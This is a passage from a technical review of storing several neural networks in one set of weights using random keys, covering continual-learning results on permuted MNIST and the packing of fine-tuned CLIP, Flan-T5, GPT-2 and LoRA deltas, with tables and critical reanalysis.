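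In a wide layer, training on one task disturbs another only slightly for most inputs. A step on one example changes a neuron's weights by a multiple of the keyed input, so the effect on another task depends on the dot product of the two tasks' keyed inputs. With random keys, the cosine between these inputs is typically about 1/√M in size, where M is the layer's width, and its sign is random. If the inputs have equal length, a step for one task therefore changes the neuron's output on another by about 9 percent as much as it changes the output on the first task at width 128, and by about 2 percent as much at width 2,048. Without keys, the overlap is much larger because ReLU outputs are never negative. Two unrelated sets of normally distributed values have a cosine of about 0.32 after their negative values are set to zero.

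The key stays the same throughout a task, so the disturbances from its thousand steps do not cancel one another. They add up to one total weight change, which the keys scramble as a whole. After K tasks, the stored weights are

W = W₀ + D₁C₁⁻¹ + D₂C₂⁻¹ + … + D_K C_K⁻¹

where W₀ is the random starting point and D_k is the total change that training on task k made to the retrieved weights. Model k began its training with W₀ and all the earlier changes already in place, so it learned to work with them. Only the changes from later tasks disturb it. The newest model therefore has no new noise from storage, while the oldest has noise from K − 1 weight changes. When someone adds up finished models, each one has noise from all the others.

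How fast an unused model erodes thus depends on how far later training moves the weights, not directly on the number of steps. To protect the old model, later training must also use unrelated keys, because more training under the same key changes that model directly.

The argument is exact for plain gradient descent, but Wortsman and colleagues used RMSProp, which divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradient. They took their settings from Cheung and colleagues' code. Sign keys keep the equivalence with RMSProp because flipping a gradient's sign does not change its size. Rotations mix the weights before RMSProp scales them, so the steps no longer exactly match those of a separate model.

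### Fifty permuted versions of MNIST

The main test uses MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits. *Towards Robust Evaluations of Continual Learning* (2018) describes the standard procedure, which uses a different random permutation of the pixels for each new task, applies it to every image, and keeps the labels the same. The shuffled images look like static to a person, but each digit still has a consistent pattern that a fully connected network can learn.

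Earlier studies usually trained networks with about 2,000 units per layer on ten such tasks. Cheung and colleagues trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 units on 50 tasks, for 1,000 steps each. They used sign keys and tracked accuracy on the first task throughout. It fell in the narrow networks but barely changed at 2,048 units, even after 49,000 steps on other tasks. Widening a network without keys brought no comparable improvement. The results are available only as plotted curves, which show how the widths rank but not exactly how much accuracy each network lost.

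One way permuted MNIST suits the method is that a pixel permutation preserves the input's length, so it already acts somewhat like a key in the first layer. Cheung and colleagues suggest this explains why, after 50 tasks, the keyed network had more large weights than the ordinary one, with a clearer difference in later layers.

They took the larger weights as a sign that the keyed network used more of its capacity and would be harder to prune (shrink by deleting small weights). Their evidence is a set of histograms of weight sizes. But a sum of 50 weight changes with random relative signs would tend to grow with every task, whether or not each change was still useful.

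Cheung and colleagues also compared kinds of key in networks with 256 units per hidden layer. Rotation keys preserved the first task best, and sign keys preserved it worst. Powers of one phase vector did at least as well as independent phases, which is consistent with the theoretical result that both give the same noise variance. Rotations may have done better because they spread the interference over all inputs, while sign keys leave each weight in its place. Cheung and colleagues attribute the advantage partly to rotations having more parameters, but this is doubtful because the keys are fixed random numbers and training stores nothing in them.

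### What the average of 97 percent covers

The paper gives exact accuracies for only one experiment, with 2,000 units in each of two hidden layers.

| Method | Average accuracy on permuted MNIST |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 61.8% |
| Sign keys | 97.6% |
| Complex phases | 97.4% |
| Powers of one phase vector | 97.2% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 97.0% |
| Synaptic intelligence | 97.2% |

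The last two methods, both from 2017, penalise changes to weights that were important for earlier tasks. Their figures come from a plot in an earlier paper. The choice of key makes little difference at the width used here. Signs do slightly better than phases, although they did worst at 256 units. Cheung and colleagues left rotations out of a comparison at 2,000 units because of the computing resources they require.

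The June 2019 version of the paper describes the table's figures as averages over the last ten of 50 tasks, but Cheung's (2019) doctoral dissertation, *Emergence of structured representations in neural network learning*, gives the same numbers for a network trained on only ten tasks. The two averages are nearly equivalent in storage noise, because in both, no tasks were trained after the newest one and nine were trained after the oldest. Neither includes a task followed by 40 others, so the table provides little information about the oldest models in a long sequence.

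The comparison with the earlier methods also favours keys. Wortsman and colleagues point out in their classification of such tests that elastic weight consolidation and synaptic intelligence do not need the task's identity at test time, whereas keyed storage must be given the right key. The gap between 61.8 and 97.6 percent therefore reflects both the protection of the weights and the information the key provides.

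### Rotating images and a thousand keys

Permuted MNIST changes abruptly from one task to the next. To test gradual change, Cheung and colleagues took images from MNIST and FashionMNIST, a similar collection of clothing images, and rotated them slightly at every training step, completing a full turn in 1,000 steps. They changed the key every 100 steps, so each of the ten keys covered 36 degrees of rotation. They measured accuracy on upright images.

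An ordinary network's accuracy on upright images fell and recovered with every turn. Keys made these swings much smaller. Rotation keys reached the highest accuracy on FashionMNIST but also had the largest drops while training used other keys. Phases and their powers were the most stable, and signs did slightly worse. These results are also shown as plotted curves.

In another variant, the key changed at every step, which gave 1,000 keys per turn. Accuracy was noticeably lower, both because 100 times as many models may interfere more with each other and because each model received far less training. The plots in Cheung's dissertation cover 50,000 steps, or 50 turns, so each model gets 5,000 steps with ten keys but only 50 with 1,000 keys. The experiment cannot show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from each cause.

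With 1,000 keys, averaging each key's phases with those of its two neighbours helped. Cheung and colleagues designed this variant for similar tasks. Their formula implies an average overlap of about 0.68 between neighbouring keys, so a step under one key also trains the neighbouring models. This would help models that have had only 50 steps of their own.

The same averaging also makes distant keys overlap. The average of three random phases between −180 and 180 degrees is more likely to be near zero than a single phase is, so even keys from opposite sides of the circle overlap by about 0.32. This overlap may be useful when every task involves the same items of clothing at different angles, but for unrelated tasks it would be an error that extra width cannot reduce.

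With only ten keys, averaging helped just slightly, which is what we would expect if it mainly makes up for too little training per key.

### New labels with the same output neurons

In the experiments described so far, each output means the same thing in every task. Cheung and colleagues also trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, followed by four sets of ten classes from the larger CIFAR-100 collection. All five tasks shared one output layer, so the same output neuron might stand for "cat" in one task and "bridge" in the next. Researchers usually avoid this conflict by giving each task its own output layer.

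The June 2019 version uses ResNet-18, a convolutional network with roughly 11 million weights. Keyed training, unlike ordinary training, preserved much of the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 while it learned the other tasks. This result is also given as a plotted curve. Cheung's dissertation uses six-layer convolutional networks for the corresponding test and describes the loss as "surprisingly small degradation". The accuracy axis on that plot is marked only up to 70 percent, so the smaller networks were far from perfect on CIFAR-10 even before they learned anything else.

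This test is harder than permuted MNIST because the network is deeper and the labels conflict, but it is easier in terms of storage. Most neurons in ResNet-18 have at least 576 inputs, and only four models are added after the first, so (K − 1)/M is below 1 percent in most layers. The experiment shows that keys can work in a convolutional network, but it stores far fewer models than the limit.

### How accuracy falls over 250 tasks

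Wortsman and colleagues used keyed storage as a comparison for their masks and ran it for much longer. They trained on up to 250 permutations of MNIST, with 1,000 batches of 128 images per permutation. They used two networks, one with hidden layers of 300 and 100 units and the other with two hidden layers of 1,024 units. They chose rotation keys because these had performed best in the 2019 paper. They reported average accuracy over the tasks learned so far.

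| Tasks learned | Keyed, 300 and 100 units | Keyed, 1,024 units twice | Separate networks, 1,024 units twice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 94.80% | 97.16% | 96.76% |
| 50 | 83.58% | 94.74% | 96.70% |
| 100 | 64.62% | 87.77% | 96.68% |
| 150 | 51.18% | 78.35% | 96.66% |
| 200 | 42.69% | 69.14% | 96.63% |
| 250 | 36.74% | 61.11% | 96.61% |

Sharing one set of weights among ten tasks does not measurably reduce the wider network's accuracy. With 50 tasks, accuracy falls by 2 percentage points, and with 250, it falls by more than a third.

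Because these averages mix new models with old ones, they hide how badly the old ones do. It is possible to estimate the accuracy of the older models from the differences between the averages. In the wider network, the accuracies of all tasks add up to 50 × 94.74 = 4,737 after 50 tasks and to 8,777 after 100. If a task's accuracy depends only on how many others came after it, the difference of 4,040 belongs to the 50 tasks with 50 to 99 successors. Their average is therefore about 81 percent. The same calculation for the other rows gives these estimates:

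| Tasks trained afterwards | 300 and 100 units | 1,024 units twice |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 95% | 97% |
| 10–49 | 81% | 94% |
| 50–99 | 46% | 81% |
| 100–149 | 24% | 60% |
| 150–199 | 17% | 42% |
| 200–249 | 13% | 29% |

Guessing would give 10 percent, so the oldest models in the narrow network do little better than guessing. In the wider network, the average after 250 tasks is 61 percent, but the oldest 50 models reach only about 29 percent. The estimate assumes that the network learns its 200th task as well as its tenth. If new tasks became harder to learn as more models were stored, the old models would be somewhat better than the table shows.

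The decline is slow at first and then steep. This fits the theory, in which a classifier can tolerate noise as long as the correct class keeps the highest score. An unused model may therefore seem intact through dozens of tasks while the correct class's lead over the others shrinks.

Keys still protect tasks much better than ordinary training does. In the same kind of estimate, tasks followed by 10 to 49 others average about 43 percent in the wider network without keys, compared with 94 percent for keyed storage.

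Methods that freeze the shared weights have no such decline. One of them, BatchEnsemble, trains a network on the first task, freezes it, and learns only a simple rescaling of the weights for each new task. With 1,024 units per layer, its average accuracy was 92.84 percent after ten tasks and 92.32 percent after 250. Keyed storage was more accurate than BatchEnsemble at 50 tasks but less accurate at 100. Accuracy with the masks of Wortsman and colleagues stayed above 95 percent throughout, even though their method had to infer the task from the image.

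On 36 versions of MNIST, each rotated 10 degrees further than the last, keyed storage averaged 95.87 percent accuracy, compared with 98.01 percent for separate networks and 48.71 percent for ordinary training in sequence. *Learning to Modulate Random Weights* (2022) later reran keyed storage as a comparison method, using two hidden layers of 256 units, and reported 96.16 percent on rotated MNIST and 93.34 percent on permuted MNIST. So the basic result does not depend on one group's implementation, at least on these easy images.

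### Comparing the results with the predicted effect of width

In theory, interference depends on (K − 1)/M, where K is the number of tasks and M is the number of inputs to the layer. With 50 tasks, this ratio is 38 percent for a layer with 128 inputs and 2.4 percent for one with 2,048. In the 2019 paper, retention of the first task improves with each increase in width, as predicted.

These experiments do not test the formula precisely, because the first layer always has 784 inputs, one for each pixel, so its ratio is 6.25 percent at every hidden width. With an alignment of 0.5, the formula would give a signal-to-noise ratio of 4 in that layer, which means a typical error half as large as the output. Yet the network with 2,048 units kept its accuracy on the first task. One likely reason is that the formula includes each of the other models at full strength, while in sequential training only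 the later weight changes disturb the first task. A wide second layer can also average out many of the first layer's errors.

In the experiments by Wortsman and colleagues, the narrow network had lost 11.4 percentage points relative to separate networks of the same size after 50 tasks, and 30.4 points after 100. Based on interpolation between the measured values, the wider network reached the same losses after about 113 and 218 tasks. It could therefore store 2.2 to 2.3 times as many models for the same loss. This nearly constant factor supports the idea that loss depends on the number of models divided by some measure of width.

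It is less clear which layer's width matters. The two networks have the same number of inputs to the first layer, but the wider one has 3.4 times as many inputs to the second layer and 10 times as many to the output layer. The observed factor lies between these values, as it should if all three layers contribute to the error. An experiment to isolate the effect of width would have to change the number of inputs to every layer by the same factor.

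The sequential design also makes a poor final score hard to interpret, because later tasks may have damaged the model or it may never have learned its task well. Recording each task's accuracy right after its training would distinguish these cases. The first-task curves show this accuracy, but only for a model that began with fresh weights. Later models start from weights that contain all the earlier ones, which could slow their learning or help it.

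The effect of task difficulty is also unknown. MNIST's ten classes are easy to separate, so a network can tolerate a lot of noise and still classify them correctly. *Improving and Understanding Variational Continual Learning* (2019) criticises tests that use 2,000 units per layer for ten permutations, calling such a network extremely large for the purpose. It recommends two hidden layers of 100 or 256 units and at least ten tasks. The 2019 comparison of key types, with 256 units and 50 tasks, meets this standard, but the experiments in the table with accuracies of about 97 percent do not. Tasks that need more of the network's capacity would probably reduce the number of models it could hold, but no experiment here varies difficulty while keeping the number of tasks, their training and the network's width fixed.

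### Compression, text and more recent work

The larger weights in keyed networks raise the question of whether one can still compress them. *Compressed Superposition of Neural Networks for Deep Learning in Edge Computing* (2021), which Marko Zeman worked on, combines keyed storage with compression in deep convolutional networks for devices with little computing power, and reports that the two can work together. Keyed weights may be less compressible than ordinary ones, as Cheung and colleagues suspected, but they evidently still contain some redundancy.

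*SuperFormer* (Zeman, Pucer and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach beyond images by using superposition to train Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on a series of text classification tasks. It had the best average results of several methods compared, including the keyed storage of 2019, with gains of 0.7 percent and 0.9 percent on two measures of how well a classifier ranks positive examples above negative ones. Total training time was 5.4 to 8.5 times shorter than for methods with similar accuracy, and the additional memory was negligible. The gains are relative to other methods for reducing forgetting, so they do not measure how much accuracy a Transformer loses by sharing its weights, or how that loss grows with the number of tasks.

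The closest papers from 2025 and 2026 study related mechanisms but do not repeat the 2019 experiments with random keys. Despite its name, Hugging Face's *Superposition in Transformers* presents a different method, which merges two versions of the language model GPT-2, one of them fine-tuned on French.

*One Adapter, Many Tasks* (2026) is closer to keyed storage, because it trains one shared add-on to a network and transforms its features differently for each task. On a sequence of 20 image tasks, deliberately choosing the wrong task lowered accuracy only from 79.97 to 75.49 percent. With random keys, the wrong key would turn the desired model into noise. The small drop suggests that most of what the add-on learns is common to all tasks, so the result is weak evidence of how many separate models can fit into the same weights.

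*Context Channel Capacity* (2026) examines why some networks forget less than others. It argues that a task signal prevents forgetting only if the network cannot bypass it. Its main example is a network that generates another network's weights from a short description of the task. In keyed storage, the network also seems unable to bypass the task signal, since the key acts on the input to every layer.

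*Sparsity, Superposition, and Forgetting* (2026) uses artificial data to study superposition in its other sense, in which features overlap in a network's activations. Strongly represented features resisted forgetting even when they overlapped heavily with others. This is consistent with the role of alignment in keyed storage, where a strong enough signal can survive considerable noise.

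## Experiments that pack finished models together

In sequential training, each new model learns to work with the noise already in the weights. Someone with twenty fine-tuned models would have to retrain them all to benefit from this. Cheung and colleagues call their method the "online complement of compression" because it uses a network's spare capacity during training instead of shrinking the network afterwards. Packing finished models is ordinary compression, and each model has to tolerate noise that was absent during its training.

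In 2025, Zhou and colleagues ran the main tests of packing finished models together. Their method, Randomized Delta Superposition, takes only the weight changes (deltas) that fine-tuning makes to a shared pretrained model, applies keys to them, and sums the results. It combines two kinds of key, as Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues had already done in an early draft, *S2* (2024).

### Storing the deltas

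Write Θ₀ for the pretrained weights, Δ_i for the delta of model i and O_i for its key. The method stores the sum

S = O₁Δ₁ + O₂Δ₂ + … + O_KΔ_K

To retrieve model i, it undoes that model's key on S, multiplies the result by a coefficient λ and adds the pretrained weights:

retrieved model i = Θ₀ + λΔ_i + λ × (the sum, over every other model j, of O_i⁻¹O_jΔ_j)

The method stores two tensors, although the paper's formula gives the stored object as a single sum, Θ₀ + λS. Retrieval needs Θ₀ separately because undoing a key on the sum would also scramble the pretrained weights. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that this doubles the memory of ordinary merging. Packing two models this way saves no memory, and packing K models reduces storage by a factor of about K/2.

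One kind of key shuffles whole layers. A transformer repeats the same block a dozen or more times, so each block has weight tables of the same types and sizes. For each type, the method puts a delta's tables in a random order, so the changes to block 3 might end up in the position for block 9. This takes almost no computation, because the program only changes where it reads each table from. Shuffling helps because a layer in one delta resembles the corresponding layers of other deltas more than it resembles the other layers in its own delta. But for any two models, the random orders still line up one pair of corresponding layers of each type on average.

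The other kind flips the signs of random columns in each weight matrix. Each column multiplies one input of the layer, so this is the same as the sign key in the 2019 paper.

Each new model adds only a random seed to the storage. Rebuilding both keys from that seed on a server processor took 0.29 seconds for the smaller image model tested and 0.66 seconds for the larger one. A model can be removed exactly only by subtracting its original delta, because the retrieved version also contains noise from the other models.

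### Why the pretrained weights stay outside the sum

Zhou, Gokaslan and colleagues, in *Interfering with Interference*, an undated earlier draft, also tried the more ambitious version, which keys the complete weights of finished models and stores a single sum. It failed on all three kinds of network they used:

- CLIP classifies images by comparing them with text descriptions of the classes. Eight fine-tuned CLIP models averaged 4.5 percent accuracy, while guessing would average about 4.7 percent.
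- Flan-T5 is a text model that had already learned to follow instructions for many tasks. The packed versions scored zero on every task for which the draft gives a result.
- GPT-2 is an early language model from OpenAI. Seven packed GPT-2 classifiers averaged 44.5 percent, the same as GPT-2 without fine-tuning.

The 2025 version of the paper omits these results, but they fit the theory, which predicts less noise from short deltas than from complete weights. If there are eight models and each delta is a twentieth as long as the pretrained weights, the seven unwanted deltas add noise about 13 percent as long as those weights. Seven unwanted complete models add noise 2.6 times as long as the pretrained weights, and this noise also obscures everything the network learned before fine-tuning.

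Sharing complete weights did work in the 2019 experiments, but those networks were trained with their keys applied. They were also much shallower than these transformers, except for the convolutional network that stored only five tasks.

Descriptions of the method sometimes leave this difference unclear. *RandES (Random Erasure Superposition)*, a documentation page for the merging library FusionBench, describes an implementation that can apply keys to either complete weights or deltas, and states that K models fit "in approximately the space of one". This is true only for complete weights, the version that failed in the draft.

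### Does the length of the interference explain the benefit?

Zhou and colleagues explain the benefit of keys through the length of the summed deltas. If the K − 1 unwanted deltas all have length L and every pair has the same cosine c, the length of their sum is

L × √( (K − 1) + (K − 1)(K − 2)c )

For identical deltas, c is 1 and the length is (K − 1)L. For orthogonal deltas, c is 0 and the length is √(K − 1) × L, because contributions in unrelated directions partly cancel. With 20 models, that is 19L for identical deltas and 4.4L for orthogonal ones. Random keys bring c close to zero whatever the original deltas were. (The paper describes interference as "negatively correlated" with the similarity of the deltas, but its own formula gives the opposite.)

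Real deltas, however, are close to orthogonal even without keys. For three of the eight CLIP models, the draft gives cosines between 0.018 and 0.029. Shuffling lowers them to less than 0.005, and sign flips lower them to less than 0.001. At an average cosine of 0.023, removing all similarity among seven deltas shortens their sum by about 6 percent. Keys raise the eight models' average accuracy from 69.8 to 89.9 percent, a much larger gain than such a small change in length could plausibly produce.

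The theory for a single neuron suggests a better explanation. Suppose one delta makes neuron 5 respond to a pattern in the layer's input, and another delta makes neuron 9 respond to the same pattern. The two deltas change different weights, so their cosine is zero. In a plain sum, neuron 9 still responds wrongly whenever the first model receives the pattern. A sign key scrambles the second delta across the inputs, so it responds to the pattern only about as much as a random direction would. Models fine-tuned from the same network probably share many input patterns, so keys can remove a lot of interference without making the summed deltas much shorter.

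*Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) notes that when adapters (small add-on weight updates) are summed, orthogonal parameters alone do not guarantee a small effect on predictions.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how many layers they keyed and how they moved them. On all eight image tasks, accuracy tended to be lower when the unwanted deltas had higher cosine similarity to each other (correlations between −0.48 and −0.97). This pattern does not settle which explanation is right, because the keys that lower the cosine similarity also scramble the responses to inputs. In one comparison, on traffic signs, random shuffling gave higher accuracy than moving every layer one block deeper, even though the shuffled deltas were more similar to each other.

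Identical deltas show another problem with measuring interference by length. Adding 20 copies of one delta and setting λ to 1/20 recovers that delta exactly, although the formula counts 19 of the copies as interference. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (2026) instead defines interference as the variance between the models' deltas, which is zero when they are identical. This definition suits plain merging, where similarity between deltas does no harm if λ is set correctly, but not merging with keys, where even identical models interfere.

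### Packing up to twenty image classifiers

The largest test uses CLIP ViT-L/14, whose image encoder has roughly 300 million weights. Zhou and colleagues packed 8, 14 and 20 fine-tuned versions, each for a different image classification task. The table gives normalized accuracy, which is accuracy as a percentage of what separately stored fine-tuned models reach. Plain addition means summing the deltas without keys.

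| Method | 8 models | 14 models | 20 models | Storage for 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model only | 68.3% | 72.8% | 69.2% | 1.59 GB |
| Plain addition | 88.7% | 84.2% | 78.3% | 1.59 GB |
| Shuffling | 98.4% | 94.6% | 92.2% | 2.87 GB |
| Sign flips | 99.8% | 99.2% | 99.1% | 2.87 GB |
| Shuffling and sign flips | 99.9% | 99.5% | 99.3% | 2.87 GB |
| Separate models | 100% | 100% | 100% | 25.84 GB |

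With both keys, 20 models take a ninth of the space of separate storage and average 93.5 percent accuracy, compared with 94.2 percent for separate models. Sign flips provide nearly all the benefit. Fine-tuning changed only the image encoder, so all the models share one text encoder, which is why the packed models take less than twice the storage of the pretrained model.

Normalized accuracy is high for every method here because the pretrained model already reaches about 70 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy. A stricter measure is the share of the improvement from fine-tuning that each method preserves. Using both keys preserves 99.7 percent of it for 8 models and 97.6 percent for 20, while plain addition preserves 65 and 30 percent.

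It is harder to say how fast accuracy falls as the number of models grows. The test with 14 models adds six tasks to the original eight, and the test with 20 adds another six, so the averages depend on the difficulty of the new tasks as well as on interference. Accuracy on the original eight tasks in all three tests would separate the two effects, but for this model the paper gives only overall averages. Three data points are also too few to show whether accuracy would keep falling gently after 20 models or drop sharply, as it did in the long training sequences on MNIST.

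The strongest competitor in this test is TALL-masks, which stores the plain sum of the deltas and a mask for each task that selects the relevant weights. It reached 98.9 percent normalized accuracy with 20 models and used 9.25 GB. This figure appears to count a whole byte for each mask entry, although an entry needs only one bit. Storing the masks as bits would reduce the total to about 3.7 GB, so keys save less storage than the paper's comparison suggests.

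Crisostomi reports that, for this network with 14 and 20 tasks, TALL-masks performs worse than a method based on singular value decomposition that compresses each delta to its most important components.

### Smaller image models, text models and adapters

Zhou and colleagues also tested a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32, on the same eight image tasks. For the text models, they used tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of English language tests. The averages below are plain accuracies, except that one GLUE task for Flan-T5 is scored by correlation.

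| Packed models | Pretrained | Plain addition | Shuffling | Sign flips | Both keys | Separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight CLIP ViT-B/32 | 48.2% | 69.8% | 81.3% | 89.6% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| Eight Flan-T5-base | 75.7% | 79.6% | 85.7% | 86.5% | 86.4% | 86.4% |
| Eight Flan-T5 adapters | 75.7% | 77.4% | 83.9% | 83.0% | 84.4% | 84.6% |
| Seven GPT-2 | 44.5% | 70.0% | 76.7% | 71.3% | 76.6% | 82.0% |

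With both keys, the CLIP models' accuracy falls most on a task of distinguishing types of car, from 78.3 to 76.7 percent. With shuffling alone, accuracy on this task is 58.5 percent, slightly below the pretrained model's.

More elaborate merging methods without keys do better than plain addition on these CLIP models. The best in the comparison, layer-wise AdaMerging, adjusts the coefficient for every layer and task and reaches 82.6 percent. Keyed storage reaches 89.9 percent with 0.89 GB, but part of its lead comes from extra memory and extra information, since AdaMerging uses only one set of weights and doesn't require the task to be specified. SMILE, which compresses each delta and uses the input to decide which ones to apply, reaches 89.3 percent with 1.23 GB.

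The eight Flan-T5 models lose no measurable accuracy on average when packed together. The pretrained model already reaches 88 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy, which makes this test less demanding. The packed models take 2.38 GB, a quarter of the space of separate models. SMILE needs only 1.81 GB and averages 85.5 percent.

The adapters in the table are LoRA adapters, low-rank weight updates trained while the pretrained model stays frozen. Each update is the product of two small matrices. Packing the adapters with keys preserves almost all of their accuracy but saves little space, because adapters are already small. Flan-T5 takes 1.19 GB by itself, 1.25 GB with eight separate adapters and 1.20 GB with the eight packed together.

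Even this saving depends on how the program adds the adapters. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* points out that an exact sum of K adapters, written as low-rank matrices, needs as many numbers as K separate adapters. The FusionBench implementation instead packs each adapter's two matrices separately and multiplies them after retrieval. This saves the space, but both retrieved matrices are noisy, and their product also contains the noise of one multiplied by the noise of the other. *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models* (2026) also adds adapters, but without keys and across different pretrained models.

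### Why GPT-2 does worse

With both keys, the GPT-2 models lose 5.4 percentage points on average, and most of the loss comes from three of the seven tasks. The table lists the tasks by the approximate size of their standard training sets.

| Task | Training examples | Separate models | Both keys | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 2,500 | 65.3% | 57.5% | 7.8 |
| MRPC | 3,700 | 80.4% | 61.0% | 19.4 |
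| CoLA | 8,600 | 76.8% | 70.3% | 6.5 |
| SST-2 | 67,000 | 91.2% | 90.2% | 1.0 |
| QNLI | 105,000 | 88.3% | 87.2% | 1.1 |
| QQP | 364,000 | 89.6% | 89.3% | 0.3 |
| MNLI | 393,000 | 82.1% | 81.0% | 1.1 |

The losses on the three smallest tasks are worse than they look. On MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing, the packed model is right 61.0 percent of the time, while always giving the more common answer would be right about 68 percent of the time. On CoLA, a test of whether a sentence is grammatical, the packed model is only about one point better than always giving the more common answer. These models have therefore lost most or all of what they gained from fine-tuning, although the average over seven tasks is still 93.4 percent of the fine-tuned accuracy.

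Zhou and colleagues do not explain this result. One likely cause is that the deltas differ in length. Each GPT-2 model made three passes through its training data, so at equal batch sizes the MNLI model took over 150 times as many steps as the RTE model. More steps usually move the weights further, and a short delta is hard to recover from a sum of longer ones. But all the CLIP models of a given size trained for the same number of steps. GPT-2's learning rate was also five times CLIP's, which probably made its deltas larger relative to the pretrained weights.

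The paper does not report the lengths of the deltas, so this remains a guess. The Flan-T5 models do not show the same losses on small tasks, but they depend less on fine-tuning. Flan-T5 reaches 76.2 percent on MRPC before any fine-tuning, while GPT-2 starts at 31.4 percent. A simple test would be to rescale the deltas to equal length before packing and store one number per model to undo the rescaling. This would protect the short deltas but make recovery of the long ones somewhat less accurate.

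GPT-2 is also unusual because sign flips alone barely improve on plain addition (71.3 versus 70.0 percent). Zhou and colleagues suggest only that the relative strength of the two keys may depend on "the nature of deltas themselves".

A software detail could also be responsible. The widely used Hugging Face version of GPT-2 stores most of its weight tables with inputs as rows and outputs as columns, the reverse of the usual layout. A program that flips the signs of columns without allowing for this would key the outputs instead of the inputs. Each neuron would then receive another delta's complete response with a random sign, and errors would no longer cancel across the neuron's inputs. The paper does not describe how the program handles this layout.

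### Choosing the coefficient and the key

The coefficient λ multiplies both the wanted delta and the noise, so it controls how strongly they affect the pretrained network but not the ratio between them.

Zhou and colleagues use one coefficient for all models in a test. They try values from 0.1 to 1.0 and choose the one with the best results on validation sets of up to 1,000 examples per task. For the eight smaller CLIP models, the best coefficient is higher with keys than without them, as we would expect if keys make full-strength retrieval less harmful. Choosing the coefficient requires some data, although creating the keys does not. Adding a model leaves the existing keys unchanged but may shift the best coefficient.

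Choosing λ to minimise the error in the weights would give a very different value. For orthogonal deltas of equal length, the retrieved weights are closest to the fine-tuned weights at λ = 1/K. With 20 models, this applies only 5 percent of the wanted delta, which leaves the retrieved weights nearly as far from the fine-tuned weights as the pretrained weights are. At λ = 1, they are 4.4 times as far away as the pretrained weights. A packed model can still perform much better than the pretrained model, because most of the added difference lies in directions where the inputs have only small components.

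Another experiment shows why the keys must preserve length. Zhou and colleagues shuffled the layers of the eight CLIP models, then multiplied each column by either a random sign (+1 or −1) or a random number from a normal distribution. Accuracy was much lower with the normally distributed numbers than with the signs, though the paper shows the values only in a plot.

This happens because retrieval has to divide by the key. Dividing by a sign changes only the sign, while dividing by a number close to zero greatly enlarges the noise in that column. In a layer with 768 inputs, the smallest of 768 normally distributed factors is typically about 0.0016 in absolute value, so retrieval multiplies the other models' weights in that column by roughly 600. The wanted delta is unaffected because its own factor cancels exactly.

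Keying only part of the network can also lower accuracy. Accuracy was highest when Zhou and colleagues keyed all layers, lower when they keyed only the feed-forward layers, and lowest when they keyed only the attention layers, which have half as many weights. But accuracy stayed about the same in a separate test that keyed every second layer within each group of similar layers.

### Larger language models

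As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a test of keyed deltas on larger language models. The GPT-2 version in these experiments has about 124 million weights, while current language models have billions or more. Recent work on storing many versions of such models usually compresses each delta separately instead of adding the deltas together. *Breaking the Compression Ceiling* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) and *D-QRELO* (2026) both take this approach, with methods that need no data.

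Compressing each model separately is a serious alternative to keyed storage because the models do not interfere with each other. *D-QRELO* compares most methods at an eighth of the original size, at which eight separate deltas take the same space as one uncompressed keyed sum. BitDelta, which stores about one bit per weight, compresses each delta to a sixteenth, so the break-even point is 16 models. Keyed storage saves space only when it holds more models than this, which also increases interference. Compressing the keyed sum would lower the break-even point, and Zhou and colleagues propose this as future work.

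The eight models in *D-QRELO* were also fine-tuned extensively and have large deltas, with an average change of 0.0024 per weight. The CLIP models that packed with almost no loss were fine-tuned for only 2,000 to 4,000 steps at a low learning rate. Larger deltas make the interference stronger relative to the pretrained weights, so the CLIP results may not carry over to heavily fine-tuned language models.

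## Retrieval when no key is supplied

In Cheung and colleagues' method, and in all the experiments with keys described above, a person or program outside the network specifies the task. An inactive policy would usually have no such person or program to select it. Some stored components take effect without outside selection. In a recent experiment with summed adapters, the pretrained model determines which adapter has an effect. In other methods, the input determines which component takes effect, but these methods need extra computation or neurons, or lose some accuracy.

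### One sum for seven backbones

In *LoRA Superposition across Pretrained Models*, Keigo Watanabe, Hiroshi Kera and Kazuhiko Kawamoto use seven frozen CLIP models as backbones. The models share an architecture but differ in their pretraining data, which ranges from 400 million to 2.5 billion captioned images. For each backbone and each of eight image classification tasks, the researchers train a separate LoRA adapter, which adds a rank-16 update to each of 24 weight matrices in the attention layers.

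For each task, they then added the seven adapters and loaded the same sum into every backbone. Backbone 1 therefore runs on the weights

W₁ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₇

although training fitted only Δ₁ to it. There is no key, no rescaling and no further training. As a control, they also left out each backbone's own adapter and loaded only the six foreign ones. The table gives accuracies averaged over the seven backbones and three training runs.

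| Task | No adapter | Six foreign adapters | Own adapter | Sum of all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of car | 81.82% | 81.72% | 85.14% | 85.03% |
| Textures | 55.13% | 55.07% | 78.54% | 77.89% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 54.17% | 54.60% | 98.55% | 98.49% |
| Traffic signs | 45.12% | 45.27% | 96.22% | 95.91% |
| Handwritten digits | 61.21% | 61.33% | 99.09% | 99.03% |
| Aerial scenes (RESISC45) | 67.63% | 67.63% | 91.23% | 91.03% |
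| Scenes (SUN397) | 69.10% | 68.53% | 79.30% | 78.54% |
| House numbers | 44.61% | 45.10% | 94.67% | 94.55% |
| Average | 59.85% | 59.91% | 90.34% | 90.06% |

On average, the sum preserves 99 percent of the improvement from a backbone's own adapter, and it improves on the unadapted backbone in all 56 combinations of backbone and task. The control rules out the explanation that the adapters share a part which helps any backbone. Six foreign adapters would also contain that part, but together they raise average accuracy by only 0.06 percentage points.

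The foreign adapters slightly reduce accuracy. On SUN397, they lower it by 0.57 points when loaded alone and by 0.76 points when added to the backbone's own adapter, which is about 7 percent of what that adapter gains. On textures, they have almost no effect alone but lower accuracy by 0.65 points when added to the backbone's own adapter. A component that has little effect alone can therefore still interfere with another. The largest loss for any backbone and task was 1.68 points, on textures.

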